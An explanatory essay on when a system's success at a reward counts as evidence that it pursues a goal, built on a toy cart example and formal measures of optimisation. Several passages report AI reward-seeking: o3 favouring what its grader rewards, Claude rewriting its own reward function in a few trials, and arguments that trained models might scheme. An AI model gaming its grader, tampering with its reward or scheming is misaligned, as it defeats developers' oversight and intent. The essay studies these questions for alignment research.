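# When success on a reward function is evidence that a system pursues a goal

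## Policies, rewards and what it means to pursue a goal

A reward function assigns numbers to the states a system reaches or the actions it takes. Engineers use reward functions to train artificial systems, and people who study animals, firms or other people write down similar rules to summarise what their subjects seem to be pursuing. A system can earn a high total with or without trying to, though observers tend to conclude that it was trying. A chess program that searches ahead does choose its moves for their effect on the result, but we can explain why a river reliably reaches the sea without saying that it has a goal.

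A success is evidence that a system pursues a goal to the extent that the success is more probable if the system has the goal than if it doesn't. Probability theory expresses this comparison as a likelihood ratio. To make the comparison, we must first specify which system succeeded, what it succeeded at, and what it would mean for the system to have the goal.

### Ten junctions

Picture a small cart driving through a building. It comes to a junction, turns left or right, comes to another, and stops after the tenth. Two choices made ten times give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible routes. Three goals for the cart differ in how many of those routes meet them:

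| Goal | What the cart must do | Routes that meet it | Share of all routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | turn right at the first junction | 512 | 1/2 |
| B | turn right at each of the first four junctions | 64 | 1/16 |
| C | turn right every time | 1 | 1/1,024 |

The single route that meets C also meets B (and A).

A policy is a complete rule for what a system does in each possible situation. The simplest policies here are the fixed routes, which depend only on the number of the junction. A cart that remembers its earlier turns could be in any of 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 situations, and its policy has to specify a turn for every one of them, including the many it will never reach. That makes 2¹⁰²³ possible policies but only 1,024 routes, so 2¹⁰¹³ different policies produce each route. Someone who watches a single run sees the route but not most of the policy.

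A trainer could give the cart one point at the end if its route meets B, and nothing otherwise. A system's score is the total number of points it receives, and a policy is optimal if no other policy scores higher. All 64 routes that meet B are optimal for this reward. For C, the trainer might instead give a point for each right turn. Only one route gets the full ten points, but eleven get nine or more, so "success" has to mean reaching some stated score or better.

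A utility function assigns a number to each outcome or course of events, and so states a candidate goal. It might, for example, assign 1 to any run that begins with four right turns and 0 to the rest, just as the trainer's reward for B does. But the trainer computes the reward and feeds it to a learning procedure, whereas the utility function is a hypothesis about what goal the cart pursues, and that hypothesis can be false even when its numbers match the reward.

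### What "does it optimise the reward?" could mean

Suppose the cart turns right ten times and so gets full marks on A, B and C. In one sense it optimises the reward for C, because its policy scores well. A cart with its steering jammed to the right would score equally well.

A separate question is whether the cart is goal-directed at all, meaning that it chooses its turns because of their expected effect on some goal and would turn differently if the effects were different. The jammed cart is not goal-directed, but a cart that plans its way to a charger is. If the charger is at the end of the all-right route, this cart also gets a perfect score on C. If the charger were moved, the cart would go to the new location and abandon C. So the cart has a goal, but C is not that goal, despite the perfect score.

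Even that last question is ambiguous, because "this reward" can mean the behaviour that the rule rewards (right turns) or the points it gives. If the trainer starts rewarding left turns instead, a cart that pursues right turns keeps turning right, while a cart that pursues points changes direction once it learns of the new rule. Until then, the two carts drive identically. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in language models trained against a grader, an automated process that scores the model's outputs. A model that pursues the grader's judgment and a model that pursues what its developers intended behave alike whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. The paper also cites a real case that closely resembles the cart, in which a game-playing agent was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned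 to run to the right through the level instead.

A system can also pursue a goal and usually fail to achieve it. Suppose a cart pursues C on every run, but its steering works only nine times in ten. If the route takes ten steering commands, the cart completes it with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. This is the cart's competence at C, meaning the probability that a system that pursues the goal will succeed.

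### Behavioural and internal readings

Philosophers disagree about what sort of fact goal-directedness is. In *True Believers*, Daniel Dennett describes two views of belief that also apply to goals. On the first, whether a person holds a belief is an internal fact, like whether they have caught a particular virus, and outsiders can make good guesses about it. On the second, it depends on interpretation, more like whether the person has style or talent. Dennett draws on both views, holding that belief is objective but that an observer can discern it only through the success of a certain strategy of prediction.

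He calls this strategy the intentional stance. The observer credits a system with beliefs and desires and predicts that it will do what would be rational given them. Any system whose behaviour can be predicted this way is an intentional system, "whatever its innards" (*Precis of the intentional stance*, 1988). This is the behavioural reading, on which a system has a goal if treating it as having that goal predicts its behaviour well. The charger-seeking cart has a goal on this reading, because the single assumption that it is trying to reach the charger predicts its turns wherever the charger is.

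The condition "predicts it well" is important here, because mere consistency with a goal is very easy to achieve. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) shows this mathematically. It starts with a policy, meaning everything the system would do in response to any sequence of inputs, and pairs it with an imagined environment that emits a hidden success signal. This environment represents both the goal and the system's beliefs about its surroundings. If no other policy would make success more probable in that environment, an observer may consistently attribute that goal and those beliefs to the system. Every system admits at least one such attribution, though it may be trivial (if success comes whatever the system does, every policy is optimal). For any deterministic policy, there is even an attribution under which only that policy is optimal.

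More than one attribution can also fit the same behaviour. The cart that always turns right fits A, B and C. The imagined environment need not match the real one either, so a cart that turns left ten times also fits C if the observer assumes it believes its steering works in reverse. On the behavioural reading, then, attributing a goal is justified only if it predicts behaviour better, or with less effort, than explanations that don't involve goals. "It is trying to turn right" predicts the jammed cart perfectly, but no better than "its steering is jammed".

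On the internal reading, a system pursues a goal only if it represents the goal and uses the representation to choose its actions. A cart does this when it stores the charger's position on a map and compares routes to it. A cart that looked up the same turns in an enormous table would behave identically but would not qualify. Defenders of the internal reading want this distinction, while others object to it. It can also be hard to say what counts as a representation, particularly in a network made of millions of numbers, and people have long disagreed even about simple machines. Some authors count thermostats and guided torpedoes as agents, as McGregor and colleagues recount, while others hold that a thermostat only behaves as if it were one.

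Recent definitions of reward-pursuit differ on whether it depends on a system's behaviour or its internal representations. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, the alignment researcher Alex Turner (2022) defines a "reward optimizer" by its behaviour. It gets lots of reward and reliably picks reward without the completed task over the completed task without reward, whether or not it explicitly represents reward. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking internally, as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A model that consistently earns reward without such a representation does not count. They still measure reward-seeking through behaviour, by changing the model's beliefs about the grader and observing the effect, and they treat the result as a property of the model only on a given range of inputs.

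On the behavioural reading, having a goal consists in a pattern of behaviour, and success is a small part of that pattern. An observer who attributed goal C to the cart would predict its ten right turns, but would also predict what it does in the other situations where its policy specifies a turn. On the internal reading, success is some evidence of a goal, as a fever is some evidence of a virus, and its strength depends on what else could cause the success. A complete record of behaviour in every situation the system could meet would therefore settle the behavioural question but might leave the internal one open.

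### Why training on a reward need not produce a system that wants it

Even a system that learned its policy from a reward may not be trying to maximise that reward. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a procedure adjusts a system according to the reward its actions receive. The field's standard textbook, by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, describes it as learning what to do "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal", which can suggest that the trained system is trying to maximise the signal. But in slides on reward in natural agents, de Font Reaulx separates the demand that reward provide update signals from the demand that it be what the agent is trying to achieve, and nothing guarantees that one thing meets both.

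Turner argues that training a system with rewards usually will not make it pursue reward. Suppose a person presses a reward button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The learning procedure makes the robot more likely to do the same in similar situations by strengthening whatever produced the action, presumably some machinery for recognising rubbish and moving an arm. It strengthens calculations about the button only if the robot was already making them and they contributed to the action. Similarly, a trainer who rewards the cart for meeting B strengthens whatever produced the four right turns, whether that was a bias in the steering, a habit of hugging the right-hand wall or a search for the charger.

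Turner gives two reasons why training that selects for high reward need not select for systems that pursue it. First, evolution selected for genetic fitness and produced people, who mostly do not try to maximise their genetic fitness, so "selected for X" does not in general imply "pursues X". Second, selection for reward is equally strong selection for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a certain object, and that object is the only red thing around, training favours agents that head for red things just as much as agents that head for reward. Turner also denies that convergence theorems show that trained systems will pursue reward. These theorems prove that, under conditions such as trying every action, certain learning algorithms end up with an optimal policy, but a real system that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

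The best-known reply came from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in the comments under Turner's essay. Christiano argued that once a system understands the world well enough, the policy "do what I expect to lead to reward" will tend to outscore the policy "complete the task", and training favours what scores higher. Suppose the sensor that counts the cart's right turns sometimes misses a cart that takes the corner fast. A cart that pursues points will slow down, which a cart that pursues right turns has no reason to do. It will earn slightly more over many runs, so training favours it. Christiano thought that only a reward function perfectly aligned with the task would remove this advantage. Steve Byrnes answered that a capable system which already cares about the task might avoid situations where task and reward diverge, much as people avoid addictive drugs. That seems plausible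 if the divergences are rare and easy to notice, but much less so if small ones are everywhere, as Lukas Finnveden objected.

So Turner's argument shows that training a system on reward does not entail that it seeks reward, but not that reward-seeking is improbable. How probable it is depends on how often reward and task diverge in the particular training run, and whether the system can tell. Olli Järviniemi takes much the same view in a review of *Reward is not the optimization target*, arguing that the essay rightly attacks the idea that systems optimise reward by definition, and that its point is compatible with reward-seeking behaviour.

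Turner has since changed his view slightly. His 2022 essay covered methods that adjust a policy directly from reward, without a learned model of the world, and he said then that he had not analysed systems that begin as pretrained language models. Such models have already learned the concept of reward before reinforcement learning starts, so in *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, Turner (2025) withdraws his earlier argument that thoughts about reward would come too late in training to become a main goal. He now considers direct reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce it spontaneously. In support, he cites an Anthropic experiment that nudged the company's Claude model towards rewriting its own reward function, which Claude did in 8 of 33,000 trials. That experiment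 measured tampering, but a system can also pursue reward without touching the mechanism that computes it, and Turner concedes that experiments on that kind of pursuit are lacking.

Højmark and colleagues have since studied a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. On some coding and alignment tasks, the model increasingly chose what it believed the grader rewarded as the run progressed. This supports Christiano's expectation about the direction in which training pushes models. It does not contradict Turner outright. He denied that systems would come to value reward primarily and for its own sake, and the measurement cannot distinguish a model that does so from one that seeks reward to protect some other aim.

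## How success becomes evidence

If training a system on a reward doesn't settle whether the system pursues that reward, an observer has to judge from its behavior. Suppose first that the observer learns only that the system succeeded. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability given new information, determines how much this should change their mind.

Write G for the hypothesis that the system pursues a particular goal, S for its success at that goal, and P(G | S) for the probability of G given S. The rule is

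P(G | S) = P(G) × P(S | G) / P(S).

The same rule holds for the opposite hypothesis, that the system does not pursue the goal, with the same P(S) at the bottom. Dividing the first equation by the second removes P(S):

P(G | S) / P(not G | S) = [P(G) / P(not G)] × [P(S | G) / P(S | not G)].

The odds after the observation (the posterior odds) equal the odds before it (the prior odds) times the likelihood ratio. Odds are the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 1% means odds of 1 to 99.

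A perfectly competent system that pursues the goal always succeeds, so P(S | G) is 1. P(S | not G) is harder to determine, because "does not pursue the goal" doesn't describe any particular behaviour. We have to say how probable each policy is if the system doesn't pursue the goal, and these probabilities make up the reference distribution. The success share is the probability that a policy drawn from this distribution does at least as well as the observed one. If a system pursuing the goal would be perfectly competent, the likelihood ratio is therefore 1 / success share.

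For the cart at its ten junctions, the simplest reference distribution gives every policy the same probability. Equally many policies lie behind each of the 1,024 routes, so each route has probability 1/1,024. Suppose an observer considers each of the three goals separately and starts at 1% for each:

| Goal | Success share | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the goal after success |
|---|---|---|---|
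| A (right at the first junction) | 1/2 | 2 | 2% |
| B (right at the first four) | 1/16 | 16 | 14% |
| C (right every time) | 1/1,024 | 1,024 | 91% |

We can check the last row by counting carts. Out of 102,400 carts, 1,024 pursue C, and all of them succeed. Of the other 101,376, one in 1,024, or 99 carts, takes the all-right route by chance. So 1,123 carts succeed, and 1,024 of them (91%) pursue C.

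The base-two logarithm of the likelihood ratio gives the evidence in bits: one for A, four for B and ten for C. An observer who starts at 1% needs about 6.6 bits to reach even odds, so only success at C is enough. An observer who starts at 50% would end at 67% after success at A and 99.9% after success at C. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) write in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* that the more policies do well on a reward function, the less evidence success gives of "deliberate optimisation".

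### Rewards that every policy earns

A constant reward is the extreme case of that relationship. Suppose the trainer gives the cart one point at the end of every run, whatever route it takes. Every policy then gets the highest possible score, so the cart is certain to get the point whether or not it pursues it. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the observer's estimate stays at 1%. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, a forum essay on when a policy can count as maximising something, treats this as the trivial case. In its setting, only the final state has value, and if all final states have the same value, all policies are optimal.

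Rare success is also not always evidence that a system pursues a goal. Suppose the cart gets its point only if it rains that day, which happens one day in a thousand. A cart that pursues the point has no better chance of rain than any other cart, so both probabilities are 1/1,000 and the ratio is 1. The formula 1 / success share would wrongly give a ratio of 1,000, because it assumes that a pursuer always succeeds. MacDermott and colleagues prove a matching result for their measure of goal-directedness, which is always zero for a utility function that the system's decisions cannot affect. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more often pursuers succeed than other systems do, so a small success share is evidence only if pursuing the goal would have helped.

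### Why counting policies is not enough

The 91% for goal C depends on the uniform reference distribution, which gives the all-right route no more probability than any other. That would be a strange assumption in a workshop where steering often jams. A better method divides the systems without the goal into policy classes, which are groups of policies that work in the same way, such as fixed habits, memorised responses or planning towards some other goal. Each class has a base rate, meaning how common it is among these systems before anyone looks at their success, and a success rate. Then

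P(S | not G) = (base rate 1 × success rate 1) + (base rate 2 × success rate 2) + …

and so on through all the classes. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, use a sum of this form to decide whether a system is better described as an agent with a goal or as a device that maps inputs to outputs. They give each possible device a weight, multiply the weight by the probability that the device would have behaved as observed, and add up the results.

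Suppose that 5% of the carts without goal C always turn right and the other 95% choose routes uniformly at random. The probability that a cart without the goal succeeds at C is now

0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 1/1,024 ≈ 0.051.

The likelihood ratio falls from 1,024 to about 19.6, and the observer who started at 1% ends at about 17%. Still only one route in 1,024 meets C, but about 82% of the carts that take it do so because they always turn right, and fewer than 2% take it by luck.

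Adding junctions doesn't help. With twenty junctions, the all-right route is one of 1,048,576, but carts that always turn right pass the new junctions as easily as the old ones, so the ratio stays just under 20.

Another goal, D, which the observer also names in advance, requires one irregular route: right, left, left, right, left, right, right, right, left, left. A cart that always turns right never takes this route, so the success share is 0.95/1,024 and the ratio is about 1,078. Success at D is therefore about 55 times stronger evidence than success at C, even though each goal requires one route out of 1,024.

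Real untrained systems favour such regular behaviour. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, studied the perceptron, one of the simplest neural networks. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the total is above zero and 0 otherwise. If there are seven inputs, each 0 or 1, and the weights are drawn at random from a distribution symmetric around zero, the perceptron outputs 0 for every combination of inputs exactly when all seven weights are negative, which has probability 1/2⁷, or 1/128. There are 2¹²⁸ possible rules for assigning 0 or 1 to each combination, so if all were equally probable, this constant rule would almost never turn up.

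A perceptron cannot carry out most of those rules. Among those it can, lopsided rules are still more probable on average than rules that split the inputs evenly. Mingard and colleagues prove that adding layers to very wide networks strengthens this tendency.

Something similar happens with movement. In *Exploration Behavior of Untrained Policies*, Adamczyk (2025) studied networks that steer through a simple space before any training. These networks tend to choose similar actions in nearby positions, so successive steps usually go in much the same direction and the path starts out nearly straight. It can curve later, since the bound on its deviation from a straight line grows with the square of the time. When Adamczyk added a barrier with a narrow gap, a single fixed network often missed the gap. Drawing a new network at every step gave wandering paths that would eventually get through.

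This was a toy model, but it suggests that an untrained cart might tend to repeat its first turn if all the junctions looked alike to its network. If it always did so, and its first turn was equally likely to be left or right, the all-right route would have probability 1/2, and success at C would be no stronger evidence than success at A.

We often cannot usefully count the successful policies for a network. Weights can vary continuously, so infinitely many settings may succeed while infinitely many others fail. But we can sample weights at random. In *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing*, Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu (2020) drew 10,000 sets of random weights for each of several small network architectures and tested each resulting network, without training, for 20 episodes on standard control tasks. In one task, CartPole, the controller moves a cart back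 and forth to keep a pole upright. Over 3% of the simplest networks scored well enough on average to count as solving it.

If that is the success share, solving CartPole gives a likelihood ratio of at most about 33, which would raise an observer's credence that the system pursues the goal from 1% to no more than 25%. The share depends on the network as well as the task. Removing the bias connections, which add a constant to each neuron's input, generally raised the proportion of high scorers. Whether all the successful networks belong in the reference distribution is also debatable. On the behavioural reading, a network that keeps pushing the cart the right way from many starting positions may already be pursuing balance. An observer who takes that view should exclude such networks from the distribution, which makes the success share smaller and the evidence stronger.

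### What the number of policies can tell us

People who argue about AI risk have disputed the same step from counts to probabilities. In a report on whether AI systems might scheme, meaning behave well in training for ulterior motives, Joe Carlsmith set out a "counting argument" that, other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer, because many different goals would lead a system to scheme and still earn high reward, while non-schemers need fairly specific goals to earn it. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) replies with a parody about a network trained on 992 of the 100 million possible addition problems with two four-digit numbers. Almost every function that gets those 992 right gets most of the others wrong, so by counting we should expect the network to fail on new problems. But networks trained this way do generalise to new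 problems.

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when nothing favours one over another. Its answer depends on how we divide up the possibilities. A cart can take 1,024 routes, but its number of right turns has only eleven possible values, from zero to ten. If we treat those eleven values as equally probable, ten right turns has probability 1/11, and success at C raises the observer's probability from 1% to 10%, instead of to 91%. The random perceptron behaves in much this way. The number of inputs for which it outputs 1 is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 127, whereas the individual rules have very unequal probabilities.

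The forum post *counting arguments in ai safety* uses Bertrand's paradox to show that "random" has no definite meaning until someone specifies how to sample. In the paradox, an equilateral triangle sits inside a circle with its corners on the circle, and we draw a random chord, a straight line between two points on the circle. The probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if we choose its two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if we choose its midpoint at random inside the circle.

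A commenter on the post objects that some kinds of goal will be rare under almost any distribution not tailored to favour them, and the post's author grants that counting should give some evidence. The cart example supports this. Probabilities cannot add up to more than one, so at most twenty routes can each have a probability of 5% or more. Someone who picked a route at random and named it as the goal could therefore be fairly confident that no common habit produces it.

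So "no evidence" is too strong. But people tend to name simple goals, such as turning right every time, and untrained networks also tend to behave simply. For goals like C, then, a small count is weak evidence of a small probability.

### The premises of the inference

The argument from success to a goal needs four premises:

1. *The observer named the goal before seeing the behaviour.* Someone who names it afterwards can always find a goal that the behaviour fits.
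2. *The list of alternatives is complete, with roughly correct base rates.* An observer who leaves out the carts that always turn right will think success at C is much rarer than it is.
3. *A system that pursues the goal would succeed at it.* If pursuers often fail, success is less probable under the hypothesis and the likelihood ratio is smaller.
4. *Nobody picked the system because it had succeeded.* If someone runs 5,000 random carts and shows us only one that turned right every time, we would almost certainly have seen a success whether or not any cart pursued C (and training can select for success in a similar way).

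If all four hold, success multiplies the odds that the system pursues the goal by 1 / success share. The observer still needs a prior. With a multiplier of 19.6, a prior of 1% rises to 17%, and a prior of 50% rises to 95%.

### Alternatives missing from the list

The second premise is hard to check, because an observer who has overlooked a possibility cannot see the gap. Suppose the observer believes that every cart without goal C chooses its route at random, and so concludes from ten right turns that the probability of C is 91%. How wrong this is depends on how many of those carts in fact always turn right:

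| Carts without the goal that always turn right | Actual likelihood ratio | Actual probability of C |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1,024 | 91% |
| 0.1% | 506 | 84% |
| 1% | 91 | 48% |
| 5% | 19.6 | 17% |
| 10% | 9.9 | 9% |

A class that makes up only 1% of these carts brings the probability of C below one half. Overlooking a class that always fails does much less harm. If 5% of the carts without the goal always turn left, the correct ratio is 1,078 instead of 1,024, and the probability of C is 92% instead of 91%. So when an incomplete list causes a large error, it usually makes the probability of C too high.

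The alternative explanation that was left out may also be a goal, as with the cart that takes the route made up only of right turns to reach its charger. Ten right turns might justify great confidence that the cart is pursuing some goal but very little confidence that it is pursuing C.

Orseau and colleagues state the assumption that either their agents or their devices explain any behaviour, "and nothing else". In their experiments, a triangle moves around a grid that contains four coloured balloons. Each agent pursues one of the balloons. The devices react to the triangle's last move and to whatever is in front of it. There are 24 possible situations with four possible moves in each, which gives about 10¹⁴ fixed rules. Neither the agents nor the devices include a triangle that heads for an empty corner. Both might predict such a triangle badly, but the probability that it is an agent and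 the probability that it is a device would still add up to one, and the evidence would favour whichever side predicted it less badly.

In principle, the list of devices could include every program that might produce the behaviour, with shorter programs given more weight. Orseau and colleagues describe this option, but no computer could calculate the weighted sum over all these programs. The list would also include an interpreter that can run any of the agents, so every agent would appear among the devices.

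A practical observer can instead set aside some probability for causes they haven't thought of. Suppose they assign 1% of the systems without the goal to such causes, and guess that half of these would succeed. Then at least 0.5% of the systems without the goal would succeed, so the likelihood ratio is at most 200. Starting from a prior of 1%, this observer could never be more than 67% confident in C from success alone, even if the cart turned right at a thousand junctions in a row.

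## Measuring how few policies do as well

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Vanessa Kosoy have each built a measure of optimisation on the idea behind the success share. Yudkowsky's measure counts outcomes and Kosoy's counts policies, and the two can give very different numbers for the same success.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, starts by ranking all possible outcomes from best to worst. He counts those that rank at least as high as the one the system achieved, divides by the total, and takes minus the base-two logarithm:

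optimisation power = −log₂(outcomes at least as good / all outcomes).

A system that achieves the second best of eight outcomes scores −log₂(2/8) = 2 bits, and one that achieves a one-in-a-million outcome scores about 20. The logarithm keeps the numbers manageable, because real successes can be very improbable. For example, randomly shuffling the letters of a book would take far more than a trillion attempts to match a play by Shakespeare.

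Yudkowsky intends the number to be evidence of an optimisation process. It measures how surprising the outcome would be without one, so a high number favours the hypothesis that there was one. But an optimisation process can be anything that pushes outcomes up the ranking, including natural selection, so it need not be goal-directed. Yudkowsky also requires that no simpler description predicts the behaviour equally well. If a coin always comes up heads, we don't need to say that it wants to, because "it always comes up heads" predicts the same thing. The cart with the jammed steering is a similar case. He thinks it is useful to talk about optimisation when we can't predict a system's individual steps but can still predict that it will end up in a narrow set of outcomes.

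### From outcomes to policies

Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, compares policies instead of outcomes. In terms of utility, her measure is

g(G | U) = −log₂ Pr[U(π) ≥ U(π*)].

Here G is the system (in Bayes' rule above, it was the hypothesis that the system has a goal), U is a utility function, and π* is the policy the system follows. π comes from a reference distribution that Kosoy calls ξ, and U(π) is the expected utility if the system followed π instead of π*. Kosoy's original formula uses losses, where lower is better, so her inequality points the other way.

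The formula uses the probability that a random policy does at least as well as the system. If it used the probability that a random policy does worse, the worst policies would get the most bits.

That probability is the success share, so g is the success share in bits. With uniformly random turns as the reference, the cart that turned right ten times gets the same 1, 4 and 10 bits for goals A, B and C as before. A cart that fails at B has utility 0, and every policy does at least that well, so its g for B is zero. Every system also gets zero bits under a constant reward.

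If the trainer gives a point for each right turn, a near miss still gets some bits. Eleven of the 1,024 routes have nine or more right turns, so a cart that makes nine gets 6.5 bits.

### Rooms and routes

Suppose each route through the building ends in one of 100 rooms, and the goal is to end in the lobby. Several corridors lead to the lobby, so 512 of the 1,024 routes end there. A cart that reaches it gets 6.6 bits if we count rooms, because the lobby is one room in 100, but only 1 bit if we count routes, because half of them end there.

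The count of routes is the right measure of the evidence. A cart turning at random reaches the lobby half the time, so even if a cart with the goal of getting there always would, arriving only doubles the odds that it has that goal. An observer who counted rooms would multiply the odds by 100. Counting rooms can also understate the evidence. If only one route leads to the attic, reaching it gives 6.6 bits of evidence by the count of rooms but 10 by the count of routes.

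*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023) avoids this problem by replacing the count of outcomes with a default probability distribution over them, which describes what we would expect if the system did nothing or took some default action. Optimisation power is minus the logarithm of the default probability of an outcome at least as good as the one the system achieved. If the cart turns at random by default, the lobby has probability 1/2 and is worth 1 bit, the same as when we count routes.

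The two measures can also differ when the outcome depends on luck. The cart from the earlier example gets its point only if it rains, which happens one day in a thousand. On a rainy day, the outcome scores about 10 bits even under the default distribution. But every policy has the same expected utility, one thousandth of a point, so Kosoy's g is zero. For cases where we know a plan's probable consequences, Yudkowsky suggests a similar variant that measures how few plans have an equally high expected utility.

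MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel also score an action by averaging the optimisation power of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probability given the action. In the rain example, every action has a 1/1,000 chance of an outcome worth 10 bits and otherwise gets zero, so every action scores about 0.01 bits.

Measuring policies instead of outcomes requires more information, though. To calculate g, we need to know what policy the system follows and what would probably have happened under other policies. We can't calculate it just from seeing the cart get its point on one rainy day, because we would know only the outcome.

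### What counts as a random policy?

Both measures need a reference distribution, and the choice can matter as much as the system's behaviour. The table gives the bits for carts that meet goals A to D under four different choices. (D is the irregular route with five right turns and five left.)

| Reference distribution | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random turns | 1 | 4 | 10 | 10 |
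| Random programs: 1/8 always turn right, 1/8 always turn left, the rest turn at random | 1 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 10.4 |
| Default action: an unsteered cart that drifts right at four junctions in five | 0.3 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 13.2 |
| Earlier carts: half always turn right, the rest turn at random | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 11.0 |

Ten right turns score between 1 and 10 bits at goal C, depending on how often the reference distribution produces the all-right route.

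*Random programs.* Kosoy suggests a simplicity prior for ξ, a distribution that makes policies with short programs more probable. The system's own policy always counts among those that do at least as well, so the success share is at least that policy's probability, which limits g. If a three-bit program produces the policy, its probability is about 1/8 and g is at most about 3 bits, however many junctions there are. That seems right for a cart whose steering may just be jammed.

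*A default action* is a natural choice when the question is what difference the system made, but it requires a definition of doing nothing. The table assumes that a cart without steering keeps rolling. If doing nothing meant staying parked, the default probability of completing any route would be zero, and every goal would get infinitely many bits.

People often use earlier systems as a baseline without noticing. Yudkowsky observes that a solution that looks obvious to humans seems highly probable to them, so they give it little weight, even if a chimpanzee would struggle to find it. He thought this was one reason people said there had been no progress in AI. Comparing a new cart with last year's carts shows whether it is better than they were. But if last year's carts pursued C, the comparison can't show whether the new one does. To find that out, we need a reference distribution that excludes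 systems pursuing C.

We also have to decide how often to draw a new policy. Suppose a cart meets goal A on 100 separate runs. If the reference cart chooses its turns afresh each time, the probability of success on all 100 is 1/2¹⁰⁰, so the success counts as 100 bits. If it picks one route at the start and repeats it, the probability is 1/2 and the success counts as 1 bit. Yudkowsky makes the related point that the programmers of Deep Blue, the chess computer, did their optimising once, while the program has to optimise every game separately.

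One reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argued in the comments that finding the default distribution is "the entire problem". Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and any measure of how much optimisation it takes must already account for that difference. Another reader worried that learning how a system works makes its success less surprising, so an observer who knew everything would never find an optimiser. The reply was that the probability is conditional on there being no optimiser. We might fully expect the cart to reach its charger and still ask how often it would get there if it weren't trying.

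That answer is right about the definition, but we still have to imagine the world without the cart's pursuit of the goal and with everything else unchanged. For the cart, we can imagine replacing the controller with coin flips. It is less clear what to replace in a firm or an ant colony, and choosing the parts to replace already requires a judgement about which parts are responsible for the pursuit.

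### Rare, good or difficult

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, raises two objections to Yudkowsky's measure in *How to measure optimisation power* (Armstrong, 2012). He asks what exactly "a million random tries" means, which is the problem of the reference distribution again. He also objects that the measure captures how hard a solution is to find, not how good it is. An AI's solution might be ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better, and he sees no reason to fear such an AI.

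One commenter replied with a problem whose solutions all have values between 0 and 1, half of them at least 0.99. It takes 1 bit to find one of the good half, and another hundred bits can raise the value by at most 0.01. On this view, the gain is small because the problem leaves little room for improvement, not because the measure is flawed. Armstrong is still right that the bits alone don't measure how much better a solution is. That matters a lot for judging danger but less for judging whether a system has a goal, because evidence of a goal depends on how probable the success was, not how valuable it was.

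Another commenter raises a stronger objection to the inference, which is that the measure ignores how hard a task is to compute. Suppose one program subtracts and another solves Boolean satisfiability problems, which ask for values of true and false that make a logical formula true. A pocket calculator can subtract, but nobody knows a method that solves every satisfiability problem efficiently. If we set the two tasks so that a random answer has the same chance of being right, the two programs get the same number of bits. So a high score doesn't show that a system plans or searches, only that it isn't answering at random.

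In a third dispute, a critic complained that the measure would give full marks to a "brain-dead algorithm", because a brute-force search that tries every possible answer will eventually find the best one. Armstrong answered that the score applies to a particular system with particular hardware and a deadline. A search that is still running at the deadline has achieved nothing and gets zero.

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel wanted a measure that reflects how good an outcome is, so that the second best of three outcomes scores higher when it is almost as good as the best than when it is barely better than the worst. This is difficult because utilities have no fixed zero or unit. Adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change the preferences they describe, so it shouldn't change the score.

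One candidate measure expresses each utility relative to the worst possible outcome, then calculates what fraction of the expected utility under the default comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. This fraction doesn't depend on the zero point or unit of the utility scale, but it does depend on what the worst outcome is, so adding an even worse outcome with zero probability could change the scores.

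They also examine John Wentworth's proposal to convert a utility function into a probability distribution, so that maximising expected utility becomes the same as minimising a quantity in bits. But the difference in bits between two actions then equals their difference in expected utility, so doubling every utility doubles the difference in bits. They conclude that "the search continues" for a measure.

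Kosoy's g avoids the problem of units because it uses utilities only to rank policies by expected utility, and rescaling doesn't change the ranking. But g, like Yudkowsky's measure, doesn't measure how much better one policy is than another.

### When a good score counts against the goal

In the comments under *Measuring Optimization Power*, one reader objected that the measure repeats a fallacy found in p-values, which statisticians use to judge whether a result could be due to chance. Both rely on the probability of a result *at least as good as* the one observed, whereas Bayes' rule uses the probability of the observed result itself. If we knew any optimiser would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome would be evidence against an optimiser, even though a random process does that well only once in 1,024 times.

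The same thing can happen with the cart. Suppose it gets a point for each right turn, and that a cart that pursues right turns makes one at each junction with probability 0.9, while a random cart makes one with probability 0.5. The last column of the table compares the probability of each exact score for the two carts.

| Right turns | Share of routes that do at least as well | g in bits | Likelihood ratio for the exact score |
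|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 10 | 357 |
| 9 | 11/1,024 | 6.5 | 40 |
| 8 | 56/1,024 | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| 7 | 176/1,024 | 2.5 | 0.49 |

A cart that makes exactly seven right turns scores 2.5 bits, but this result roughly halves the odds that it is pursuing right turns, because a cart pursuing them would usually make more. Learning only that it made *at least* seven would raise the odds almost sixfold.

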